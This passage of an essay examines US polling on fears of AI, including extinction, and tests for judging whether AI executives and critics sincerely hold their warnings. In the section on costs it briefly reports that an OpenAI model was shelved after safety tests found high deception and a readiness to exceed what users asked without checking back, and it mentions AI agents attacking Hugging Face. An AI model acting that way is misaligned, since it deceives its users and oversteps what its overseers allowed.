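| Research!America | AI presents significant risks such as job loss, loss of privacy or data abuse | 33% (2020), 49% (2026) |
| Pew | More concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025), 45% (April 2026) |
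| Bentley-Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025), nearly 40% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |

Only the YouGov series is about extinction. The others measure a broader unease, and someone could give the worried answer without having heard of superintelligence.

The most widely reported figure of 2026 comes from a one-off poll for Politico. Forlini reports that 63% of Americans in the poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) gives the breakdown: 17% thought it almost certain, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% a small one and 7% none. Public First, a research company unconnected with the political network of the same name, did the survey online from 13 to 15 September. This was less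 than a week after Coxon's post and immediately after the heads of the AI companies had called for a slowdown.

### How wording changes the answer

In two YouGov polls from the summer of 2025, the level of public fear about AI depended heavily on the question. In late June, YouGov (2025) asked people how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 43% were very or somewhat concerned. Seven weeks later, YouGov (2025) asked people to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list, and only 16% picked "Robots / artificial intelligence". It came fifth, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%), and one point ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis.

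The answers are compatible. The June question let people worry about AI without worrying any less about nuclear war, while the August question made them choose among threats and asked about likelihood rather than concern. But a newspaper could cite the first poll to report that nearly half the country fears extinction from AI, or the second to report that hardly anyone ranks it near the top.

Mentioning a particular danger also makes people more worried. In April 2023, YouGov first asked about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about specific causes, and 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity and 46% about AI doing so. Both figures were higher than 43%, even though the first question covered every possible cause.

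YouGov checked whether the order and wording of its questions affected the answers. Its first poll that April had asked about the pause letter, which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", just before asking about extinction. After readers complained, a second poll changed the order and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. The result was still 46%. YouGov also tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% with no arguments given, 61% with the letter's argument, and 60% with arguments from both sides.

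The Quinnipiac poll from late September 2026 found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is ten points above Politico's figure, but "threaten" is weaker than "destroy", and people can be concerned about something they think is very unlikely. A poll that the Future of Life Institute (2025) commissioned found that half of Americans thought advanced AI very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards", which sceptics could also believe.

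### Where extinction ranks

When pollsters ask about many worries at once, extinction ranks near the bottom. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 18% of respondents were very concerned about extinction. YouGov asked separately about 15 other things AI might do, and the share who were very concerned ranged from 37% for reinforcing society's biases to 63% for misleading video and audio deepfakes. Loss of human oversight in decision-making came second, at 57%. This suggests people do worry about control, though perhaps more about an insurer's software refusing a claim than about a machine takeover.

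Americans also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% said autonomous AI agents. If the movement were the main source of the fear, we'd expect the second answer to be more popular, since the movement mostly warns about loss of control. Still, a third of the country is a large share for an idea that only a few people on internet forums discussed twenty years ago.

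Expecting AI to cause human extinction doesn't seem to change many people's priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports an early-summer survey of 3,008 registered voters. In the survey, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction left AI out of their top two.

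This is odd if people mean what they say, because hardly anything could matter more than everyone dying. Perhaps they think it is far off, or that politicians can't prevent it. Perhaps some are using the question to say that they dislike where AI is going. Similarly, Caroline Hickman and colleagues found in 2021 that over half of young people in ten countries agreed that "humanity is doomed" because of climate change, and most of them presumably went on making plans. The movement gave people like this a way to express their unease more than it caused it.

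### What the timing shows

The largest jump in the Pew series came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% to 52%. ChatGPT had come out two weeks before the first survey. In the eight months between the surveys, tens of millions of people tried it, OpenAI released GPT-4, the movement published both of its open letters, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google. The polls can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the product.

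The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Even if the warnings caused the whole 15-point rise, they would account for less than a third of the total. This is only a rough ceiling, because concern might have fallen after 2021 without the warnings.

The YouGov series fits Sacks's argument less well. When YouGov (2023) repeated its question in November, six months after the extinction statement, concern was slightly lower than in April. A year later it had dropped to 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. It then recovered, but in April 2026 it was no higher than three years earlier. Over roughly the same period, Nirit Weiss-Blatt's count of the money spent on existential risk from AI rose from half a billion dollars to over a billion. The Bentley-Gallup survey also found that attitudes to AI improved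 for two years before they worsened in 2026.

If donors had been running an effective campaign to spread fear, concern about extinction should have grown between 2023 and 2025, and it didn't. But some of their money wasn't meant to persuade anyone, and the series began just after the pause letter, when concern may have been unusually high.

The effect of Coxon's post is harder to determine. The high figures from Politico and Quinnipiac came after it, but neither poll had an earlier result for the same question. Quinnipiac does have an earlier result for its question about daily life, and the share expecting more harm than good hardly changed, from 55% in March to 53% in late September. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that this share had risen by 11 points in a year, so the big rise came before Coxon resigned. The question might not detect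 a new fear of extinction, since people wouldn't normally think of extinction as part of their daily lives.

By September people had also heard about real incidents. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and the breach of the Australian Medicare portal became public in the same month as Coxon's resignation. A person who became more afraid that autumn may have been reacting to what AI agents had done, to Coxon, or to the chief executives who agreed with much of what he said. A pollster would have needed to ask the same question in June, August and late September to separate these causes.

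The movement's influence doesn't easily explain why the two political camps have diverged. In 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. But YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry about extinction from AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Later that month, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

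Liberals and conservatives had heard the same warnings, but they had different views of the government, which had sided with the AI industry against regulation. Liberals may have come to fear AI partly because Donald Trump was promoting it, and conservatives may have discounted the warnings for the same reason.

### Jobs, data centres and personal use

Jobs are the most obvious other cause of the public's unease. McClain and Park report that 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 61% to 73%. In the same two years, the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% to 55%, while older groups changed much less. Young people looking for a first job have reason to worry about AI whether or not they have heard the movement's arguments.

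Differences between age groups also show that fear of extinction and general hostility to AI are separate things. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. But in Pew's survey that August, young adults were the least hostile group, with 42% more concerned than excited, compared with 61% of the oldest. If fear of extinction had been driving the hostility, young adults should have been the most hostile.

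The opposition to data centres has little to do with extinction either. Lichtenberg writes that three trackers found opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026, when opponents became a majority for the first time. A Reuters/Ipsos survey before Coxon's post found 77% of people worried about higher electricity rates. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found less opposition than some other pollsters, but 49% of its respondents still opposed new data centres in their area, while 21% supported them. Lichtenberg thinks this anger is one reason so many people listened to Coxon after mostly ignoring similar warnings. Hinton's resignation in 2023 came before any such backlash.

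Using AI doesn't reliably reassure people. In April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never did, though frequent users were probably also younger. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that by August 2026 daily users were about as worried about AI in general as everyone else, at 48% compared with 50%. It also found that the share of Americans angry about AI had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30% before Coxon had said anything.

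People who fear AI mostly give practical reasons. When Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) asked Americans who thought AI unsafe to explain why, the main reasons were inaccurate information, misuse by bad actors, and too little control or regulation. Only the last is close to what the movement says, and many of the movement's critics say it too.

Company executives probably added to the fear as well, even though Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may believe executives they distrust when those executives admit that their product is dangerous, because the admission seems to go against their own interest.

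### What news editors and readers wanted

Weiss-Blatt thinks the movement has far too much influence on the news, but she also found reasons why journalists would print frightening stories without that influence. In Freethink, she describes interviews with reporters who cover AI. Matthew Hutson of the New Yorker told her that people naturally pay more attention to threatening news. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said that such news gets more clicks, and that congratulating a company on its AI doesn't hold anyone to account, which is a large part of what news is for.

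She gives examples of such stories drawing many readers. Steve Rose of the Guardian said his article on worst-case scenarios drew five times as many readers as the one on best-case scenarios. Ian Hogarth's essay warning of "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. Microsoft's Kevin Scott called Kevin Roose's account of a disturbing conversation with the Bing chatbot one of the most-read stories in the New York Times' history.

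The Guardian article quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky in its headline, so the movement supplied some of what readers wanted. But Roose's story was about what a Microsoft product had written to him. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica pointed to an older influence, the films everyone has grown up with in which AI takes over the world.

These reading figures also suggest that counting articles may understate how much people read about existential risks. Only about 7% of articles on AI's harms mentioned those risks, but if each had five times as many readers as the others, they would account for over a quarter of all the reading. This is only an illustration, since Rose was comparing two articles, but it shows how a few stories could have a large effect.

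Lichtenberg describes another way fear can spread, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade". People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. A cascade can start because one post happened to get noticed early. Cascades amplify true warnings as easily as false ones, so the 110 million views of Coxon's thread are not evidence that he was right or wrong. A cascade seems to describe September 2026 better than manufactured fear does, because most people who spread the thread had no connection to any donor.

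### Whether attacking "doomers" backfired

Forlini suggests that the Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism may have made things worse for the industry. She writes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since officials began attacking the movement, and cites the Politico poll. But Politico's pollster finished its interviews on 15 September, when the campaign had barely started, and a single poll can't show growth without an earlier result to compare it with.

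Later polls don't settle the matter. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of Americans held that view, and Quinnipiac found that 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. The campaign clearly didn't win the public over, but it's less clear whether it backfired. Quinnipiac's figure for "more harm than good" barely changed, which suggests that the campaign made little difference either way. It may have had more effect on Republicans, who are now much less worried than Democrats.

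### Violence

Some critics think the movement's language is dangerous even if it has little effect on most people. Weiss-Blatt shares Torres's worry that such high stakes can seem to justify anything. She cites talk of burning down AI laboratories and shooting the people who build AGI, along with the air strikes that Yudkowsky proposed. He meant for governments to carry out the strikes and has argued that attacks by individuals would be wrong and wouldn't stop AI, but a frightened reader might miss that distinction.

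In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, but nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old and said he had been carrying a document about the danger of human extinction from AI. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to developing the most powerful AI systems, condemned the attack and acknowledged that the suspect had taken part in its online chat server. Altman wrote afterwards that fear of AI was justified, and asked people on all sides to tone down their rhetoric.

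If the prosecutors' account is accurate, fear of extinction was part of the motive, but investigators would need messages that urged or approved of violence to show that anyone in the movement encouraged him. The attack also doesn't show whether the fear is reasonable. People have committed crimes over abortion, animal experiments and the climate, and in each case millions of others who shared the belief committed no such crimes.

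Campaigners do have a particular responsibility to avoid encouraging violence. Telling people that a few named executives are about to kill every child on Earth sounds like making a case for self-defence, and one condemnation after an attack may not undo that. Campaigners can reduce the risk by saying, each time they give the warning, that violence is wrong and would discredit their cause. AI companies, whose staff have described the danger from AI in equally stark terms, have the same responsibility, as do officials who call effective altruists enemies of the country's way of life.

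## How to tell motivated messaging from sincere concern

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, so how seriously they take a warning depends partly on whether they think the speaker is sincere. We can't directly observe what Sam Altman or Timnit Gebru believes, but we can look at what people wrote years ago, what they tell colleagues and what they are willing to give up. None of this evidence is conclusive, and it should count in the same way for people who warn of extinction and people who dismiss the danger.

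### Lies, bullshit and convenient beliefs

The most widely accepted definition of lying is saying something you believe to be false so that someone else will believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of George, who tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. If the enemy has none, George is wrong, but he isn't lying as long as he believes what he says. Likewise, an executive who announces a 25% chance of catastrophe is lying only if he privately believes the chance is higher or lower.

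Bullshit differs from lying, because a liar has to have a view about the truth in order to hide it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's central claim in *On Bullshit*, as quoted by Reitsma (2025) in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, is that the essence of bullshit is "indifference to how things really are". An executive would be bullshitting if he said that AI might kill everyone because it went down well at conferences and he had never asked himself whether it was true, though he might still be right. The New Republic's *On Bullshit* agrees with Frankfurt that bullshit need not be false, but adds that the bullshitter does deceive people, because he has to conceal his indifference.

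Motivated reasoning is harder to detect because the person sincerely believes what she says, even though she believes it because it is welcome or useful. WHDH's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers* reports that Geoffrey Hinton consoled himself over his part in developing AI with what he called "the normal excuse", that someone else would have done the work if he hadn't. Altman had used much the same reasoning in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, writing that people almost certainly couldn't stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He may have been correct, but the conclusion was very convenient for him because he wanted to start an AI laboratory.

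That email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI email archives*, collects it with many others, including a rare confession of motivated reasoning. In September 2017 OpenAI's founders were negotiating a new company structure that could have given Musk control of any AGI they built. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of financial returns drive their decisions. They hadn't objected to Musk's control earlier because they thought their own shares were good enough.

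A sincere speaker can also mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary went on a date with Valentino last night, but she answers, truthfully, that he has been ill for the past two weeks. Philosophers call this paltering, and most don't count it as lying. An executive who talks to senators about extinction so that they won't ask about his chatbot's effect on teenagers is paltering, even if extinction terrifies him. If he simply thinks that extinction matters more, he isn't trying to deceive anyone, but the senators may still not learn about the chatbot's effect on teenagers.

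A statement can serve the speaker's interests and still be sincere. A dentist who tells a patient to have a tooth filled may believe the advice, be right about it and look forward to the fee. Whether she would have given the advice without the fee and whether she would have given it without believing it are separate questions, and they may have different answers. In June 2015 Altman and Musk were considering a public letter about regulating AI. Altman suggested holding it back until their laboratory was under way, then releasing it with a message that the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed. This is motivated messaging, because he was choosing the timing for its effect, but it gives us no reason to think he didn't believe what the letter said.

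### Early statements

What people said before they had anything to gain from it is good evidence of sincerity. Altman published his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* in February 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and OpenAI did not yet exist. The post contains most of the argument that AI companies' critics now call a sales pitch. He wrote that a superhuman machine wouldn't need to be evil to kill us. It might not care about us and wipe us out while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria any harm. He recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and said that surviving such machines might not be possible.

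The post makes it very unlikely that Altman invented his fear to sell ChatGPT. But only three months after the post, he proposed an AI laboratory to Musk, who was rich and already warning about AI. Altman might have had a laboratory in mind when he wrote the post, or wanted people like Musk to notice it. Even if he was sincere, his later, more cheerful remarks are better evidence of what he has thought since 2015.

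The older parts of the existential-risk movement do well on this test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year in August 2015, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Both had been warning about AI for a decade or more, and the work was a poor way to get rich. Their early start rules out later incentives as the original motive, but their staff still had modest salaries and reputations that depended on the danger being real.

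Paul Christiano's case is useful because his new job gives him a reason to be reassuring. He published high estimates of the risk in 2023, and in September 2026 he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. The week he joined, he wrote, as quoted by Axios, that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". A director who cared only about OpenAI's share price would probably have given a milder warning.

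### Private statements

Private messages that contradict public ones are among the best evidence of insincerity, because people usually have less reason to perform for a colleague than for the public. The emails from Musk's lawsuit mostly show people who were afraid, though often of something other than extinction. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", because he thought a victory for the company would put one mind in charge of the world. Brockman and Sutskever told Musk in 2017 that one of OpenAI's goals was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they feared one under him as well as under Demis Hassabis.

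The emails about publicity are even more revealing. Days before OpenAI launched in December 2015, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. The two men then exchanged drafts of its opening paragraphs, in which they promised to benefit humanity, spread AI widely and keep its power out of the hands of a few. Neither draft mentions extinction. If the founders had thought fear of extinction was their best recruiting tool, they would surely have mentioned it there. The emails are evidence about only one launch, when OpenAI had no product, but critics who call extinction warnings a sales pitch have lacked documents of this kind, and these emails are evidence against their claim.

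The private emails about openness look worse for OpenAI. The company's launch announcement spoke of distributing AI's benefits as broadly and evenly as possible. Scott Alexander objected at once in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), comparing this to sending every household instructions for building an atomic bomb. Someone forwarded the essay to Musk. Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", and Musk agreed.

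The public record is less damning than readers often suggest when they quote this exchange as proof of bad faith. That March, Brockman drafted answers for a fact-checker at Wired, writing that giving research away was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. So OpenAI was prepared to tell the public that its openness might end. It left out the part about recruitment, which makes this selective emphasis rather than a lie.

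Private writing can mislead us too. Altman's emails to Musk were private, but he was asking Musk for money and support, so he had good reason to sound as worried as Musk was. The emails we have are also selective, because Musk's lawyers chose ones that would hurt OpenAI and OpenAI published others that would hurt Musk. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Brockman wrote the title's question in his journal days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. The entry is good evidence that he was thinking about getting rich, but it may have been a passing thought, and he could have wanted a billion dollars and feared AI at the same time.

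The trial didn't settle what Brockman and Altman had intended. In May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The case therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI's founders were honest or that they were dishonest.

### Costs

An act is a costly signal of a belief if someone who didn't hold the belief would be unlikely to accept the loss it involves. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a fairly good one. He left after four months, and employees' shares don't start to vest until six, so he gave up all of his. He told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Axios adds that other researchers, particularly from Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, by which time their shares had presumably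 vested.

The relevant measure is what the person gives up minus what they gain. Coxon became famous within a day, which may help him a good deal if he wants to write a book, run a campaign or work for an organisation that AI safety donors support. He also kept his OpenAI shares and might profit if Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI, but that isn't a very plausible motive because he accused both companies and was harsher about OpenAI.

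Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google is a much weaker signal of sincerity than people tend to assume, because his reputation was secure and he didn't give up much by leaving. He was 75 and said it was time to retire (TechPowerUp's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton Departs Google* (2023)). He had worked there part-time for a decade. Google had also paid US$44 million for the company he founded with two of his students, as Startup Daily reports.

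His departure is still informative because it removed an incentive to keep quiet. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes him explaining that he left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. He denied that he had left to criticise the company, and said that it had "acted very responsibly". He also told the BBC that his praise for Google would be more credible if he didn't work there. Critics apply the same reasoning to AI executives.

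Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, took a bigger risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the policy and let him keep the shares.

A sacrifice is evidence only of the belief that motivated it. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, so his departure shows little about how much he fears extinction. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra likewise shows little about whether the company fears extinction. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October, until its own researchers raised concerns. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't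 Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people asked of it without checking back.

Dropping a finished model like GPT-6.1 Astra is expensive, and OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, which makes a publicity stunt less likely. But a model that deceives its users is a bad product, so a company that cared only about its customers and its legal bills might have shelved it too. The decision also cost OpenAI less than it first appears, because the company had other new products to sell in October. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. The episode is decent evidence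 that OpenAI takes its safety tests seriously, but only slight evidence about whether Altman fears extinction.

### Rules and forecasts

Someone who thinks a product could kill everyone should be willing to accept binding rules on it. In the email proposing OpenAI, Altman told Musk that they would obviously comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. By that standard, OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047 counts against him. But a sincere person can oppose a bill because it is badly written. Support can also be insincere, because the rule would hurt competitors more, the company already does what it requires, or it has no chance of passing. Support is stronger evidence of sincerity when the rule is likely to become law and would hurt the speaker's own company more than its rivals, though few executives have been in a position to offer such support.

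Looking for specific claims mainly helps to detect bullshit. A person who doesn't care what is true has no reason to risk being contradicted by events, so we'd expect him to stay vague. Coxon's statement that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade is at least partly checkable, because journalists can ask them. His evidence about what happens inside the companies is more specific than his evidence about the end of the world, and it should carry more weight.

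A specific claim can also be part of a pitch for money. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that within three years robotics should be completely solved, AI should prove a long-standing unproven theorem, and AI systems should consistently win programming competitions. He thought there was a real chance of reaching AGI not long after that. Robotics was nowhere near solved in 2020. In the same email he wrote that OpenAI needed large amounts of capital and should discuss how to get it. Sutskever probably believed his forecast, since he had staked his career on it, but founders who want money often make confident predictions with dates.

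Vagueness isn't proof of insincerity. When the BBC asked Hinton about a 10% chance of extinction, he said the figure seemed reasonable to him but that nobody really knew how to make a sensible estimate (quoted in Samrat X and Sharma, 2026, *The men building AI want us to fear it*). His answer is vaguer than Evan Hubinger's estimate, but I see no reason to trust it less.

### Changes of mind and different audiences

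When someone changes their mind, it helps to ask whether the change followed new facts or new interests. Hinton had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. According to Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, he had expected language systems to remain inferior to people, and the companies' progress in 2022 began to worry him. He had spent his career on this technology, so the new belief was unwelcome, which makes motivated reasoning a poor explanation for it.

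Altman's views on licensing moved the other way, towards his company's interests. He proposed licences for powerful AI in 2023 and called a similar idea disastrous in 2025, when OpenAI was much bigger and the government more hostile to regulation. This looks bad, but it doesn't prove he was insincere either time, since he may have learned in between how slowly agencies work. A person who never changes her mind isn't necessarily a fraud either, because fanatics are usually sincere.

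A similar test is to compare what people tell different audiences. Before OpenAI's launch, Musk suggested writing one announcement for the general public, so that people would want the laboratory to succeed, and a longer, more technical one for recruits. This isn't dishonest, since a doctor also explains a diagnosis differently to a patient and to a surgeon. It would be dishonest if the two versions couldn't both be true, for example if a company told legislators that it might lose control of its models and told customers that it never would. Consistency doesn't prove sincerity, though, because a disciplined liar tells everyone the same story.

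### A worked example in odds

Suppose a researcher resigns from an AI company, losing her shares as a result, and warns the public about extinction a few weeks before the company's share sale. She is either sincere or strategic, where "strategic" means she would have given the warning whether or not she believed it. The numbers here are invented and serve only to show how to combine clues.

Start with even odds, 1 to 1. Suppose a sincere person is ten times likelier than a strategic one to resign at such a cost. Suppose also that a sincere person has a 50% chance of speaking just before a share sale, and a strategic person an 80% chance, because the timing suits her. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the starting odds by the ratio for each clue:

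1 × 10 × (0.5 ÷ 0.8) = 6.25

The odds are now 6.25 to 1 that she is sincere, a probability of about 86% (6.25 ÷ 7.25). The suspicious timing lowered the odds, but the resignation raised them much more.

Her chief executive gives the same warning in the same week. He keeps his job and his shares, and he lobbies against a rule that would bind his company. Suppose a sincere executive has a 20% chance of doing that and a strategic one a 60% chance:

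1 × (0.5 ÷ 0.8) × (0.2 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 0.21

This is a probability of about 17%. Two people said the same words in the same week, and it is reasonable to believe one and doubt the other.

The results depend heavily on the numbers assumed. If the researcher was about to retire anyway, as Hinton was, sincerity might make her resignation only twice as likely. The odds that she is sincere would then be 1.25 to 1, a probability of about 56%. If the rule was so badly drafted that half of all sincere executives would have opposed it, the probability that the chief executive is sincere would rise from 17% to about 34%. People who disagree about a speaker's sincerity could usefully say which of these ratios they dispute.

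The calculation also counts people who have talked themselves into a convenient belief as sincere, so a high probability of sincerity doesn't rule out motivated reasoning.

### Clues that depend on each other

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each clue would be just as informative to someone who already knew the others. Suppose the researcher resigns, a newspaper reports that she lost her shares, and a friend confirms it on television. Counting a factor of ten for each would give odds of 1,000 to 1. But there was only one resignation, and the newspaper and the friend only make us surer that it happened.

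The same mistake can make a speaker look worse. If the chief executive repeats his warning in five interviews before the share sale, a critic might multiply by 0.5 ÷ 0.8 five times and conclude that the chance of his being sincere is under 9%, before considering the lobbying. But he probably decided once what to say and then repeated it, so the five interviews together deserve little more weight than one.

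The first calculation for the researcher has a subtler version of this problem. Timing a warning for a share sale is suspicious because the speaker might profit from the sale. The researcher had resigned and given up her shares, so she no longer had that reason to choose the date. The timing should therefore hardly count against her, and its ratio should be close to 1 instead of 0.5 to 0.8. That would put the odds back at about 10 to 1, or 91%. The second ratio should compare how likely the timing is among sincere and strategic people who have resigned and lost their shares, not among all speakers.

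Critics and defenders both tend to count related pieces of evidence as if they were independent. Ten researchers who left one company may have reached their judgements separately, or they may all have been persuaded by the same argument. Similarly, a list of ten executives with shares in AI counts as only one fact about the industry.

### The same tests for the critics

People who dismiss the danger of extinction also have incomes and reputations to protect. In 2025, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who works at Gebru's institute, published *The AI Con*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book warning that AI is on course to kill everyone. Each book sells better if readers believe its claim. But royalties are weak evidence of insincerity, since people usually write books about things they already believe.

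Gebru was studying the harms of facial recognition years before she had an institute to fund, and she lost a senior job at Google because she refused to take her name off a paper. She gave up more than Hinton did by retiring. This is evidence that she is sincere about the dangers of large language models, but it doesn't support her separate claim that companies talk about extinction to distract people, which is about other people's motives. She also has an interest in that claim, because foundations that want to reduce AI's present harms are more likely to support her institute if they think extinction is a distraction. She could make the claim easier to test by saying what a company that sincerely feared extinction would do differently.

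David Sacks has had investments and a government office at stake. He sold many of his AI holdings when he joined the Trump administration, which was a real cost, though ethics waivers let him keep some. The light regulation he favours would help technology investors generally, and blaming donors for the public's distrust of AI suited an administration that had sided with the industry. To his credit, his dare to OpenAI and Anthropic was a claim that could turn out to be wrong. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra sixteen days later, and if he meant the dare as a test, he should give that decision some weight.

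Jensen Huang's case shows a limit of the tests. Nvidia earns more when companies build more data centres, so he would probably say that AI is safe whether or not he believed it. His reassurance is therefore almost no evidence of his sincerity. If, to make up a figure, the chance of his saying it were 90% either way, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the odds that he is sincere wouldn't change. An employee who fears AI can prove it by giving up shares, but a chip-maker who sincerely thinks AI is safe has no obvious way to show it, because his belief matches his financial interest.

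Someone who is sure that AI won't cause a catastrophe should think it cheap to promise to pay for one. Huang could show that he is sincere by supporting strict liability for AI accidents, including some liability for the companies that supply the chips, or by betting a large sum against a serious incident by a given date. Investors who call the danger imaginary could do the same.

The private-statement test is unfair to OpenAI in one respect. Musk's lawsuit exposed years of its founders' emails and one founder's journal, while nobody has published comparable material from Nvidia, Sacks's investment firm or Gebru's institute. Most organisations would look more calculating if strangers could read their discussions of publicity. Until someone sees the critics' emails, the embarrassing passages in OpenAI's emails are weak evidence that its founders are less sincere than anyone else.

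### Sincerity and truth

All seven tests are about what speakers believe. Samrat X and Sharma complain that the argument in September 2026 sorted people into those who thought AI might kill everyone, those who thought the AI bosses were trying to fool the public, and those who didn't know. The first two beliefs are compatible, and Samrat X and Sharma propose a fourth camp for people who think both may be true.

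Sutskever seems to have been sincere when he predicted that robotics would be solved by 2020, and he was wrong. A person can also say something true while trying to deceive. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses as an example, soldiers ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins, so he lies and sends the soldiers to the cemetery. They find Gris there and arrest him.
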